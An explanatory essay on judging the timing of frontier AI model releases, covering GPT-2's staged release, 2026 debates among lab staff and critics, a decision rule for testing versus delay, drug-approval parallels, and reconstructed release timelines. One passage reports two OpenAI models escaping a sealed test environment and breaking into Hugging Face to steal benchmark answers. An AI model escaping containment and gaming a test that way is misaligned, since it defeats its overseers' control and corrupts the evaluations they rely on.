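# Have frontier AI labs released models too early or too late? How to judge release timing

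## What it means to release a model, and how the dispute began

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and they mostly decide for themselves when outsiders can start using a new one. Since at least 2019, some critics have accused the companies of releasing models before anyone understands what they can do, while others have accused them of withholding useful systems for fear of harms that then fail to appear. Both complaints are about the release date, which is hard to define because several groups of people normally get access to a model between the end of training and its public release.

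### From finished training to public use

When a company trains a model, it produces a large file of numbers called the model's parameters, or "weights". Anyone who has this file can run the model, and everyone else depends on those who have it for access.

| Stage | Who gains access | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff and systems | Yes, at any time |
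| Outside testing | Evaluators whom the company invites | Yes |
| Limited release | Chosen outside partners only | Yes, by closing their accounts |
| General release through an app or programming interface | Any customer or member of the public | Yes, though at a cost to everyone who has come to rely on the model |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone who takes a copy of the file | No |

Internal deployment is the stage that outsiders see least. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and found no real governance of that stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a legal regime that requires little disclosure about internal use and imposes duties mainly on external release. In most of the cases that Stix and colleagues examined, the word "deploy" could cover more than public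 release, and sometimes it explicitly included internal use. A company's stated "deployment" date may therefore not be the date when anyone outside the company got access to the model.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of outside access to a model, from fully closed through staged, hosted and programming-interface access to downloadable and fully open. (A programming interface, or API, lets other people's software send requests to the model.) With hosted or API access, the company keeps the model file and answers requests on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, cap the number of requests and cut a user off. It can also withdraw the model from everybody, though that doesn't undo what users have already done with it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls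 and then restored access, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, so its release is final. A user who has the file can run the model without anyone's permission and can weaken or remove safety controls such as content filters. Restricting who may download the model helps only somewhat, because recipients can pass the file on. In 2022, Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion gradually, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later. The more common term "open source" is less precise. Seger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that people use it both for models with downloadable weights and for fully open ones that come with their training data and code.

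A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before release. The developer reports the tests, risks and safeguards in a system card. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks require which safeguards before it uses or releases a model. These policies often rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has nearly the same access to a company's systems as an employee.

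A hold is a period in which a company has a usable model but keeps it from general release. The company makes an early-release error if it releases the model when waiting longer would have prevented harm that outweighed the benefit lost. It makes a late-release error if it waits when the benefit lost outweighs the harm prevented.

### GPT-2, 2019

The public argument about holding back models developed around GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could continue a prompt fairly coherently for a page or more, though it often needed a few tries and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

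In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI offered researchers a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to allow some time for discussion.

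OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November, the day Synced (2019) reported it. (OpenAI's first posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) OpenAI did not use the term "staged release" until May, when it defined it as the gradual release of a family of models over time. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the February stance. Each smaller model was meant to serve as a trial for the next larger one.

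In the meantime OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger versions, and their findings were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to score the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI took the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model further on four kinds of extremist writing, from white supremacist to jihadist, and used it to generate synthetic propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but three months earlier OpenAI had written that a detector would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9% in real use.

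*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's monitoring of public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. The team found discussion of misusing GPT-2, including a few explicit plans, but no sharing of malicious code and no campaign. The people discussing misuse showed little technical skill. Their interest, which the team attributed to press coverage of the February announcement, had faded by mid-May. In November OpenAI summed this up as "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The Verge quoted that line in *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019), a headline stronger than OpenAI's original wording.

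People who thought the delay needless had more or less expected this. Their best argument was that others could copy the model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model partly to show that they could. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that OpenAI could no longer rely on obscurity once it had described the method and released the small version. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had built GROVER, a system of the same type for generating fake news, raised a different objection. Their largest version recognised text from the GROVER family with 92% accuracy, and they argued from this that releasing large generators helps defend against generated fake news, although they at first held back their own larger versions. OpenAI answered that release also enables the misuse, and that no detector was good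 enough to rely on.

The absence of observed misuse does little to vindicate the critics about the spring of 2019. OpenAI was watching public forums, where amateurs talk. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals could be at work unseen, and that several governments had experimented with the model. For most of the period the public had only the smaller versions, so nobody observed what an immediate full release would have done. The last stretch of the delay is harder to defend on grounds of risk. Other groups released larger language models between August and November, and OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

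### How "staged release" changed its meaning

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each time permanently publishing the weights of a somewhat more capable model. Today "staged release" usually means giving more people access to a single model over time.

The meaning of "staged release" has shifted in the literature. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* still described the small first version of GPT-2 as a way to buy time, but it proposed that a neutral third party, perhaps a "staged release board", choose which organisations got early access. Auditors would then not need to fear losing access if they published something unflattering. By 2023, Solaiman had put GPT-2 in the same category as Stable Diffusion, where the plan had been to widen access to a single system. In a third usage, the stages are degrees of openness. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*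 (2026) suggested publishing the research papers first, then an interface for trying the model, and finally the weights.

This change affects how to judge a release date. Under the 2019 scheme, the public got a weaker version first and could learn from it, but no release could be undone. A company that gradually widens access to a hosted model can still restrict it again, but the first outside users get the model's full capability immediately. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI split into restricted tiers in 2026 after US officials objected, is a staged release only in this later sense.

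### The two complaints in 2026

Some employees of frontier AI companies now worry that the companies are moving too fast. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 of them published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the full text. The signatories warn that once AI systems automate AI research, capabilities may outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them. They write that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing the frontier, should that become necessary.

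The signatories ask nobody to slow down now and propose no change to any release date. They mention releases only once, in a passing reference to existing work on monitoring them. They also agree on little beyond the request. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks that survival requires a coordinated slowdown, while a colleague who also signed opposes stopping. By early August, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison (2026), but a rough count from LinkedIn headcounts put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

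Others find all this too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to end in human extinction by default, accused the signatories of understating the danger. Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, expressed partial support, putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network made the complaint closest to release timing. He read the July statement as evidence that competition was pushing the companies to release products before they knew how to control them.

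On the other side, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, says there is a "0% chance" that the world will end in 2030 and calls the public warnings irresponsible. As Hong (2026) notes in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Nvidia supplies the chips behind much of the industry's growth, so Huang has an obvious commercial interest in speed. But he also says that the industry should not go faster than it should, and Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, recalls him saying a few weeks earlier that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

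David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now co-chair of President Trump's council of technology advisers, says the fear is "becoming a panic" and that China would race ahead during any pause. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that safety is the companies' own job. He objects to compulsion, and has likened compulsory pre-release testing to a motor-vehicle office with models waiting in a queue, a remark quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). But he wrote on 13 September that if Anthropic and OpenAI find their unreleased models frightening, they should slow down without asking permission, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). So Sacks and the July signatories both accept that a company may hold back a model it considers dangerous.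 They disagree about whether a company can realistically do that alone, and whether the state should be involved at all.

Advocates of open models have a separate complaint, that closed release concentrates power in the few companies able to build these systems. This is one of their oldest arguments, and Solaiman counts it among the most prominent. By this reasoning, a model available only through a company's interface is still partly withheld, however many customers it has. In July 2026, supporters of open models published an open letter of their own, invoking the tradition of building on existing technology that drove open-source software. Anthropic did not sign it, and Willison reports that the company replied three days later, warning of cyberattacks and biological attacks and denying that it had ever sought a ban on open weights.

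### Training, internal use and release

Much of this dispute is about which models should be created, rather than when to release them. Coxon and the July signatories are mainly concerned with whether to train more capable models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to a security breach that month by saying it had forced the company to pause training.

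The breach happened during an internal OpenAI test. Two models escaped a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the benchmark they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a more capable research prototype that, as Nolan quotes OpenAI, "was never intended for public release", so no choice of release date could have kept it out of Hugging Face.

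Release is the decision about outside access. In late September, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits that users set, according to its head of safety systems, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Withholding a model from the public leaves the other two decisions open. A company can still use the model to work on its successor, and only its own staff have access during the hold.

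## A standard for "too early" and "too late"

A company with a finished model can release it today or test it for another week. The extra week may reveal a serious fault before anyone gets hurt, but the people who would have used the model go without it in the meantime. Anyone who calls a release too early or too late is claiming that the company weighed the benefit of more testing against the loss to users wrongly, so it helps to write out that comparison.

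### The rule

Waiting one more week is worthwhile if

p × d × L > B + R

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value for the example below |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model has a serious fault nobody has found | 30% at the start |
| d | Chance that a week of testing finds the fault, if there is one | 11.8% |
| L | Harm avoided by fixing the fault before release | $2 billion |
| B | Weekly benefit of the model over the best one already available | $20 million together with R |
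| R | Any other weekly cost of the delay to society | (included above) |

The left side is the harm that a week of testing prevents on average, and the right side is what people lose by waiting that week. A serious fault could be a dangerous ability that the testers missed, a safeguard that users can easily get around, or a tendency to act outside instructions. We measure B against the best model already available because people who can use a nearly equal model lose little by waiting. R covers losses to everyone else, such as attacks on software that defenders would have repaired with the model's help.

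A lab makes an early-release error if it releases the model while the left side is still larger, and a late-release error if it holds the model after the right side has become larger. The size of p alone is not enough to decide whether to wait. Even if the chance of a serious fault is 30%, waiting only helps if the testers have a fair chance of finding it.

### How clean tests lower p

Suppose that testing takes τ weeks on average to find a fault, and that the rate is constant, so a fault that has stayed hidden for a month is as likely to be found next week as it was in the first week. The chance that a fault is still hidden after t weeks is then e^(−t/τ), and the chance of finding a still-hidden fault in any one week is d = 1 − e^(−1/τ). If τ is 8 weeks, d is 11.8%.

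A clean week, in which the testers find nothing, is evidence that the model is sound, but weak evidence, because most faulty models would also get through the week. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 300 have a serious fault. In the first week the testers find about 35 of the faults. That leaves 965 models with a clean record, and 265 of those are faulty, or about 27%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for any starting value:

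new p = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

The chance of a fault is easier to follow over many weeks as odds (the chance of a fault divided by the chance of no fault). Each clean week multiplies the odds by e^(−1/τ), so if τ is 8 weeks, the odds halve about every five and a half weeks.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented, and they describe no real model.

| Clean weeks so far | Chance of a hidden fault (p) | Harm that one more week would prevent, on average |
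|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $70 million |
| 1 | 27% | $64 million |
| 4 | 21% | $48 million |
| 8 | 14% | $32 million |
| 12 | 8.7% | $20.5 million |
| 13 | 7.8% | $18 million |

At the start, a week of testing prevents $70 million of harm on average and costs $20 million, so the company should wait. The expected benefit equals the cost when p falls to about 8.5%, just after the twelfth clean week. A company following the rule would release the model at about that point, with roughly a one-in-twelve chance that it still had a serious fault. Another week of testing would then have only about a 1% chance of finding the fault, too low to justify the cost of waiting, even though the remaining risk may seem high.

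### Why looking one week ahead is enough

In the example, it is enough to consider only the coming week. As long as tests come back clean, p only falls and the other quantities stay the same, so each week of testing is worth less than the one before. If the next week isn't worth the delay, no later week will be, so ten weeks together can't be worth it either.

This argument fails when testing becomes more valuable later on. A worrying result or a late change to the model can raise p. Some tests also give no answer until they finish. Suppose a three-week study has a 30% chance of exposing the fault, but only at the end. The first week looks worthless on its own because d is zero. But the whole study, if begun at the start of the example, prevents $180 million of harm on average and costs $60 million. In such cases, the company should compare the whole study with releasing now.

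The rule also gives companies with poor tests an awkward reason to release sooner. If faults took 80 weeks to surface instead of eight, a week of testing would prevent only about $7 million of harm, and the rule would favour immediate release despite a 30% chance of a serious fault. That is correct as a comparison between releasing this week and next, because such slow testing achieves very little. But the company could also decide not to release the model at all. The expected harm is 30% of $2 billion, or $600 million, which equals 30 weeks of benefit at $20 million a week. If a better model will replace this one within 30 weeks, society does better without the release. So the expected harm of a release must also be smaller than its benefit over the model's useful life. A low d is a poor excuse for releasing early, because it depends partly on how much the company chooses to spend on testing.

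### Releases that a company can undo

L is the harm avoided by fixing a fault before release, and it depends on what the company could still do afterwards. Suppose the company hosts the model and could roll it back once the fault appeared, which would limit L to $400 million. The first week of testing would then prevent only about $14 million of harm on average, less than the $20 million it costs. The company should therefore release at once, as it should for any p below about 43%.

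With open weights there is no rollback, so L stays at the full $2 billion and the company should wait until p is down to 8.5%. That is a fifth of the acceptable chance of a fault when the release can be rolled back, even though the model, the tests and the fault are the same. This argument for a stricter standard for open weights holds even if open models are no more dangerous in themselves. But if outsiders could do so much more with the weights that the weekly benefit were also five times larger, the two standards would be the same.

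For some faults, L is nearly as large for a hosted model as for an open one, because a rollback can't retrieve instructions that users have already copied or undo damage done within hours.

A limited release can also make a model safer by the time of general release without delaying it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that chosen partners find faults twice as fast as the company's own testers, and that their use of the model recovers half of the weekly benefit. If misuse by the partners is negligible, general release should still come after about 12 weeks, but the chance of a remaining fault by then is about 2.3%, compared with 8.5% without the partners.

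### The same two errors in drug approval

Drug regulators have faced this choice for decades. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a useless drug, patients suffer the side effects for nothing. If it rejects or delays a good one, patients go untreated.

In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that a new drug worked, not just that it was safe, and removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's review. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not sold before) fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate how many companies would have introduced without the new law, he fitted a model to the earlier years, based mainly on the size of the drug market, and got about 41 a year.

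Peltzman estimated that consumers lost $300–400 million a year in benefits, plus about $50 million from weaker price competition. He weighed these losses against savings of at most $100–150 million on ineffective drugs, a figure he cut by more than half because demand for such drugs soon fell anyway. He concluded that the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

Peltzman argued that the new rules had reduced the number of drugs without doing much to sort good from bad, and that an arbitrary quota would have had about the same effect. In the terms used above, he was claiming that the delay was long and d was close to zero. His evidence for this is weaker than his wording suggests. By the American Medical Association's assessments, 16 of the 80 new drugs introduced in 1960–62 were of unproven value or worse value than an alternative, against 9 of the 94 introduced in 1964–70. He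 discounted this drop as too likely to be due to chance. He also left drug safety out of the study, though he reported that a separate analysis of unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the net loss larger.

A clinical trial normally allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the threshold for each disease that would minimise the total expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the usual allowance, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than current practice.

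The working-paper version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), shows where such numbers come from. In it, Montazerhodjat and Lo scored the severity of each disease and of the side effects of medical treatment by the deaths and disability they cause per patient. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05 and side effects 0.07. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer therefore does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one. They also counted the harm from delay, since each extra trial participant makes everyone else wait longer for an effective drug. As a result, the best trial for a pancreatic cancer drug has 1,027 patients in each group, and the best one for a prostate cancer drug has 2,414.

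Their answer depends heavily on the starting odds. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that a new drug has a 50% chance of working. If that chance is 60%, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer jumps from 27.9% to 51.2%. An argument over a model's release date can turn in the same way on how likely a fault seemed before testing began. (These thresholds are not comparable with the 8.5% in the worked example. They give the chance that a useless drug passes, whereas p is the chance that a model which has passed is faulty.)

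Releasing a model differs from approving a drug in several ways. Montazerhodjat and Lo could estimate harms from national health statistics, but no comparable statistics exist for a general-purpose model. The FDA also judges a drug for a particular condition, while a model's general release covers tutoring, programming and computer intrusion, each of which might deserve its own date. Patients bear most of the risk of a drug that they take in hope of a benefit, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted fraud may never have used the model. Some users will search a model for weaknesses as soon as they can access it, but patients don't try to make a drug fail. Finally, an AI company that approves its own model earns money from it, while the FDA doesn't earn money from the drugs it approves.

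### Economic models of slow adoption

Economists have asked the broader question of how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it proves to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, by the same Bayesian formula that applied to weeks of clean tests in the testing example.

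Their condition for adoption also has the same form as the release rule. A sector should switch when the immediate gain exceeds the product of four factors: the chance of a disaster, the rate at which it would arrive, the probability of being unable to switch back, and the loss that would follow. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest. In their illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, a disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive, and half of the adopting sectors can't switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

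In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth also threatens larger losses. In addition, when most of the benefit lies far in the future, a few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison. The result depends on the damage exceeding the technology's output in the sectors concerned. Where the damage is smaller, faster growth raises the best rate of adoption.

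The model's most important assumption is that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only by using the technology.

Whether immediate adoption is worthwhile can depend on whether people can reverse it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and has a 40% chance of also causing harm of 3 in each. If everyone adopts it at once, the expected result for the first period is a loss of 0.2. If use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and people can drop it, they have a 60% chance of keeping a benefit of 1 in the second period, so the expected total is a gain of 0.4. If they can't drop it, the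 second period also carries a 40% chance of a net loss of 2, and the expected total becomes a loss of 0.4.

Gans concludes that when people learn by doing and can reverse course, the chance to learn favours faster adoption. When they can't reverse course, someone who expects the technology to be beneficial should slow down, while someone mildly pessimistic may have reason to start small to learn whether it is beneficial. Acemoglu and Lensman allow for this possibility. They made their assumption about learning for simplicity, and they suggest that future work study experiments in a few sectors.

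So the disagreement is mostly about where harms show up, which for AI models depends on the harm. Testers can check before release whether a model gives usable help with a cyberattack. They can't observe how millions of students will change their habits once they have the model, and Gans gives education as a case where laboratory testing would miss such longer-term effects. Delaying release therefore makes sense for the first kind of harm but mostly postpones discovery of the second. Neither paper can be used to set a release date, because both deal with adoption across an economy and the 40 and 60 years come from illustrative numbers.

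### Good decisions with bad outcomes

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias. In the worked example, a company that waits 12 weeks and releases at the right time still lets a serious fault through about once in twelve releases, while a company that releases immediately avoids this 70% of the time. A fair judgment of either company depends on what it knew, and what it could have found out with reasonable effort, when it decided.

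Outcomes still provide some evidence of how careful a company was. Suppose half of all companies are careful and release when the chance of a serious fault is 8.5%, while the rest are hasty and release at 30%. Suppose also that every serious fault eventually comes to light. If a serious fault appears in a company's model, the chance that the company was hasty rises from 50% to 78%. If none appears, it falls only to 43%. With these numbers, a harmful release is fairly good evidence of haste, but a harmless one is only weak evidence of care.

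Some outcomes are also easier to see than others. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market advocacy group, argues that the FDA has an incentive to delay because newspapers can identify people killed by a bad drug, while those who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". The argument partly applies to AI. A person defrauded with the help of a new model can tell a reporter, but nobody can point to the research that a hold prevented. However, the benefits of a successful hold are just as hard to see, because a fault the company fixed before release harms no one and makes no news.

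### The company's interest and society's

The quantities in the rule are meant to cover society as a whole, but a company deciding for itself would use its own. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the $2 billion harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the first week of testing is worth about $7 million to it. If it would earn $20 million a week from release, it will release at once, even though waiting 12 weeks would be best for society. This can happen even if the company isn't reckless and judges the risk correctly.

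Acemoglu and Lensman reach the same result for whole economies, where firms that bear only part of the damage adopt a new technology too fast, and sometimes in the wrong order, because the most profitable uses may be among the most harmful. One remedy is a tax equal to the expected damage to others. Another is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until there is more evidence that it is safe. For a single model, the closest equivalent might be to release it for ordinary work while restricting its riskiest functions.

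However, a company's interest doesn't always favour haste. Its revenue excludes what users gain beyond the price they pay, so it may undervalue an early release. It may also fear scandal or regulation more than the underlying harm warrants, which would put it in the position that FEE ascribes to the FDA. But its revenue also includes sales to customers won from rivals, which are no gain to society if the rival's model served them as well, so it may overvalue an early release. Judging which error was larger requires evidence about the particular company.

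### What the rule cannot settle

Applying the rule requires a number for L, and people disagree about what belongs in it. Seidman, a political scientist writing about drug regulation in 1977, observed that the balance of risks and benefits depends on values that are hard to state or quantify and that people may not share. This is even more true of AI, where some of the disputed harms have no market price. An advocate of open models might count the concentration of power in a few companies as a harm from every week's delay, and so include it in R. Someone else might leave it out and add the spread of political disinformation to L.

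Such disagreements move the release date less than one might expect, because each week of clean tests reduces the odds of a fault by the same proportion. If L is $20 billion instead of $2 billion, the company in the example should wait about 31 weeks instead of 12. A tenfold difference in estimated harm therefore moves the release date by about four and a half months, which is still a long time for a product that may soon be replaced by a better one.

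The rule also adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. A model that saves a hundred million people a few minutes a week might pass easily even if it exposed a few thousand to ruin. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge the same problem with drugs, which can bring small benefits to many patients and devastating consequences to a few. They note that a patient dying of pancreatic cancer and a drug company's shareholders see the risks differently. They suggest an advisory board on which patients, and possibly doctors, executives and regulators, would estimate the harm from each kind of error, while the FDA would make the final decision. When an AI company sets its own release date, the people who might be harmed have no comparable say in the estimate.

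The rule is least reliable for catastrophic risks. It treats a small chance of an enormous loss the same as a large chance of a modest one if the average loss is the same. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same simplification, and warn that the results can change greatly if people are averse to risk or the possible harm includes human extinction. Even someone who accepts the averaging needs to know the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Suppose that a model might have a fault that could cause $20 trillion of damage, and that testing would again take eight weeks on average to find it. If the chance of such a fault is one in 10,000, the first week of testing prevents $235 million of harm on average, and the company should wait. If the chance is one in a million, that week prevents only about $2 million of harm, and the company should release at once. An observer can't determine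 from a few months of clean tests which starting estimate was right.

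## Reconstructing the dates from outside

To apply the release rule to a real model, an outsider needs to know how long the company waited before releasing it and what it did in that time. Companies usually announce little beyond the date of general release, so the outsider must work out the earlier dates from system cards, evaluators' reports, share prospectuses and the press.

### Five dates

A full timeline has five dates: the end of training, the first use by the company's own staff, the first test by an outsider, the limited release and the general release.

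When a developer reports the end of training, it may mean the end of either of two stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data, usually over weeks or months. In the second, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and carry out long tasks. The system card is the first place to look for the date. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 gives August 2022 as the end of training and describes months of further work on the model after that.

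Companies rarely announce when their staff started using a model, but evidence of the date sometimes appears elsewhere. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has a chart of how much code each person at the company contributed, which marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. According to Tech Trenches, a programmer's blog that is very critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June.

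Outside testers often publish their own reports. If a report describes tests in March, the tester first got access in March or earlier. Dates given only as months should not be made more precise, because the gap between "July" and "September" could be anything from one month to three.

The table below covers eight models. The dates for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3 come from OpenAI's system cards and announcements, and from Microsoft's announcements about the Bing search engine. The dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Google's announcements, and those for Llama 2 come from Meta's announcement and the model card Meta published with the weights. The dates for Anthropic's models come from Tech Trenches, The Indian Express and Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg article. A dash means that these sources give no date.

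| Model | End of training | First internal use | First outside test | Limited release | General release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | – | OpenAI began recruiting testers in August 2022 | 7 February 2023, in a preview of Bing | 14 March 2023 | OpenAI; Microsoft |
| GPT-4o | – | – | Early March 2024 | – | 13 May 2024 | OpenAI |
| o3 | – | – | By 20 December 2024, on an early version | – | 16 April 2025 | OpenAI |
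| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | – | – | 25 March 2025 as "experimental", 17 June 2025 as stable | Google |
| Llama 2 (open-weight) | July 2023 | – | – | – | 18 July 2023 | Meta |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | – | – | February 2025 | Infobae |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | – | – | 22 September 2026 | Tech Trenches |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 2026 | – | – | – | None by 5 November 2026 | The Indian Express |

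The column for first internal use is empty, so it is impossible to tell how long the company had sole access to any of these models.

Even the rows with more dates need careful reading. GPT-4 took between six and seven and a half months to get from the end of training to general release, and Llama 2 took at most two and a half weeks. The two companies may have meant different things by training, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI was patient and Meta hasty. OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 after its training ended in August 2022, while Meta's training dates may include all the equivalent work on Llama 2. Some users also had GPT-4 through the new Bing five weeks before its official release, but they didn't know it because Microsoft only confirmed on 14 March that Bing had been running on it.

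For o3, the table shows almost four months between the first known outside test and general release. But ARC Prize, which ran that test in December, later reported that OpenAI had released a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested, so the four months separate two models with the same name. A model's functions can also be released at different times. Outside testing of GPT-4o continued until late June 2024, about six weeks after the public got its text and image functions, partly because its voice functions came later.

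### Why a long gap is weak evidence of caution

A company may finish a model before it has the hardware to serve it to millions of people. In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had run out of GPUs, the chips that run its models, so GPT-4.5 went first to subscribers on the most expensive plan and to others about a week later. A company also has to set prices, build the model into its app and make it cheap enough to run. Its marketing staff may want to wait for a conference or a rival's announcement. Any of these can delay a release by weeks, and from outside the delay looks the same as safety testing.

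A short gap between the end of training and release can make testing look briefer than it was. Developers save copies of a model during training, and evaluators can start testing those before training ends, as some of GPT-4o's outside testers did. A company that does this might release a model within days of finishing it and still have tested for months.

Internal use makes the gap even harder to interpret. While the company uses the model to develop its successor, rivals can't study the model's answers or train their own models on them, and the chips that would have served customers are free for research. Holding the model back may therefore suit a company that cares only about winning. The length of the gap is weak evidence of how much weight the company gave to public harm, unless there is other evidence of why it waited.

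In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own launches, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae, he ordered more tests, which took almost a week. The team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

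That account includes a specific worry, the work done to resolve it, and a result, so it is better evidence of caution than GPT-4's seven months alone, even though the delay was tiny. But it comes partly from Amodei himself, who spoke to Bloomberg and called the decision "painful".

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has had one of the closest outside looks at a company's unreleased models. It had access to internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. It looked at benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and internal staff surveys, and held about 15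 interviews, according to the passages that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces.

The report gives the dates when Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, identified by codename. The Indian Express lists them as July for Model 2, August–September for Model 3 and September–October for Model 4. When METR's access ended, Model 2 had therefore been finished for three to four months, Model 3 for one to three months and Model 4 for at most two months. METR also identified a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

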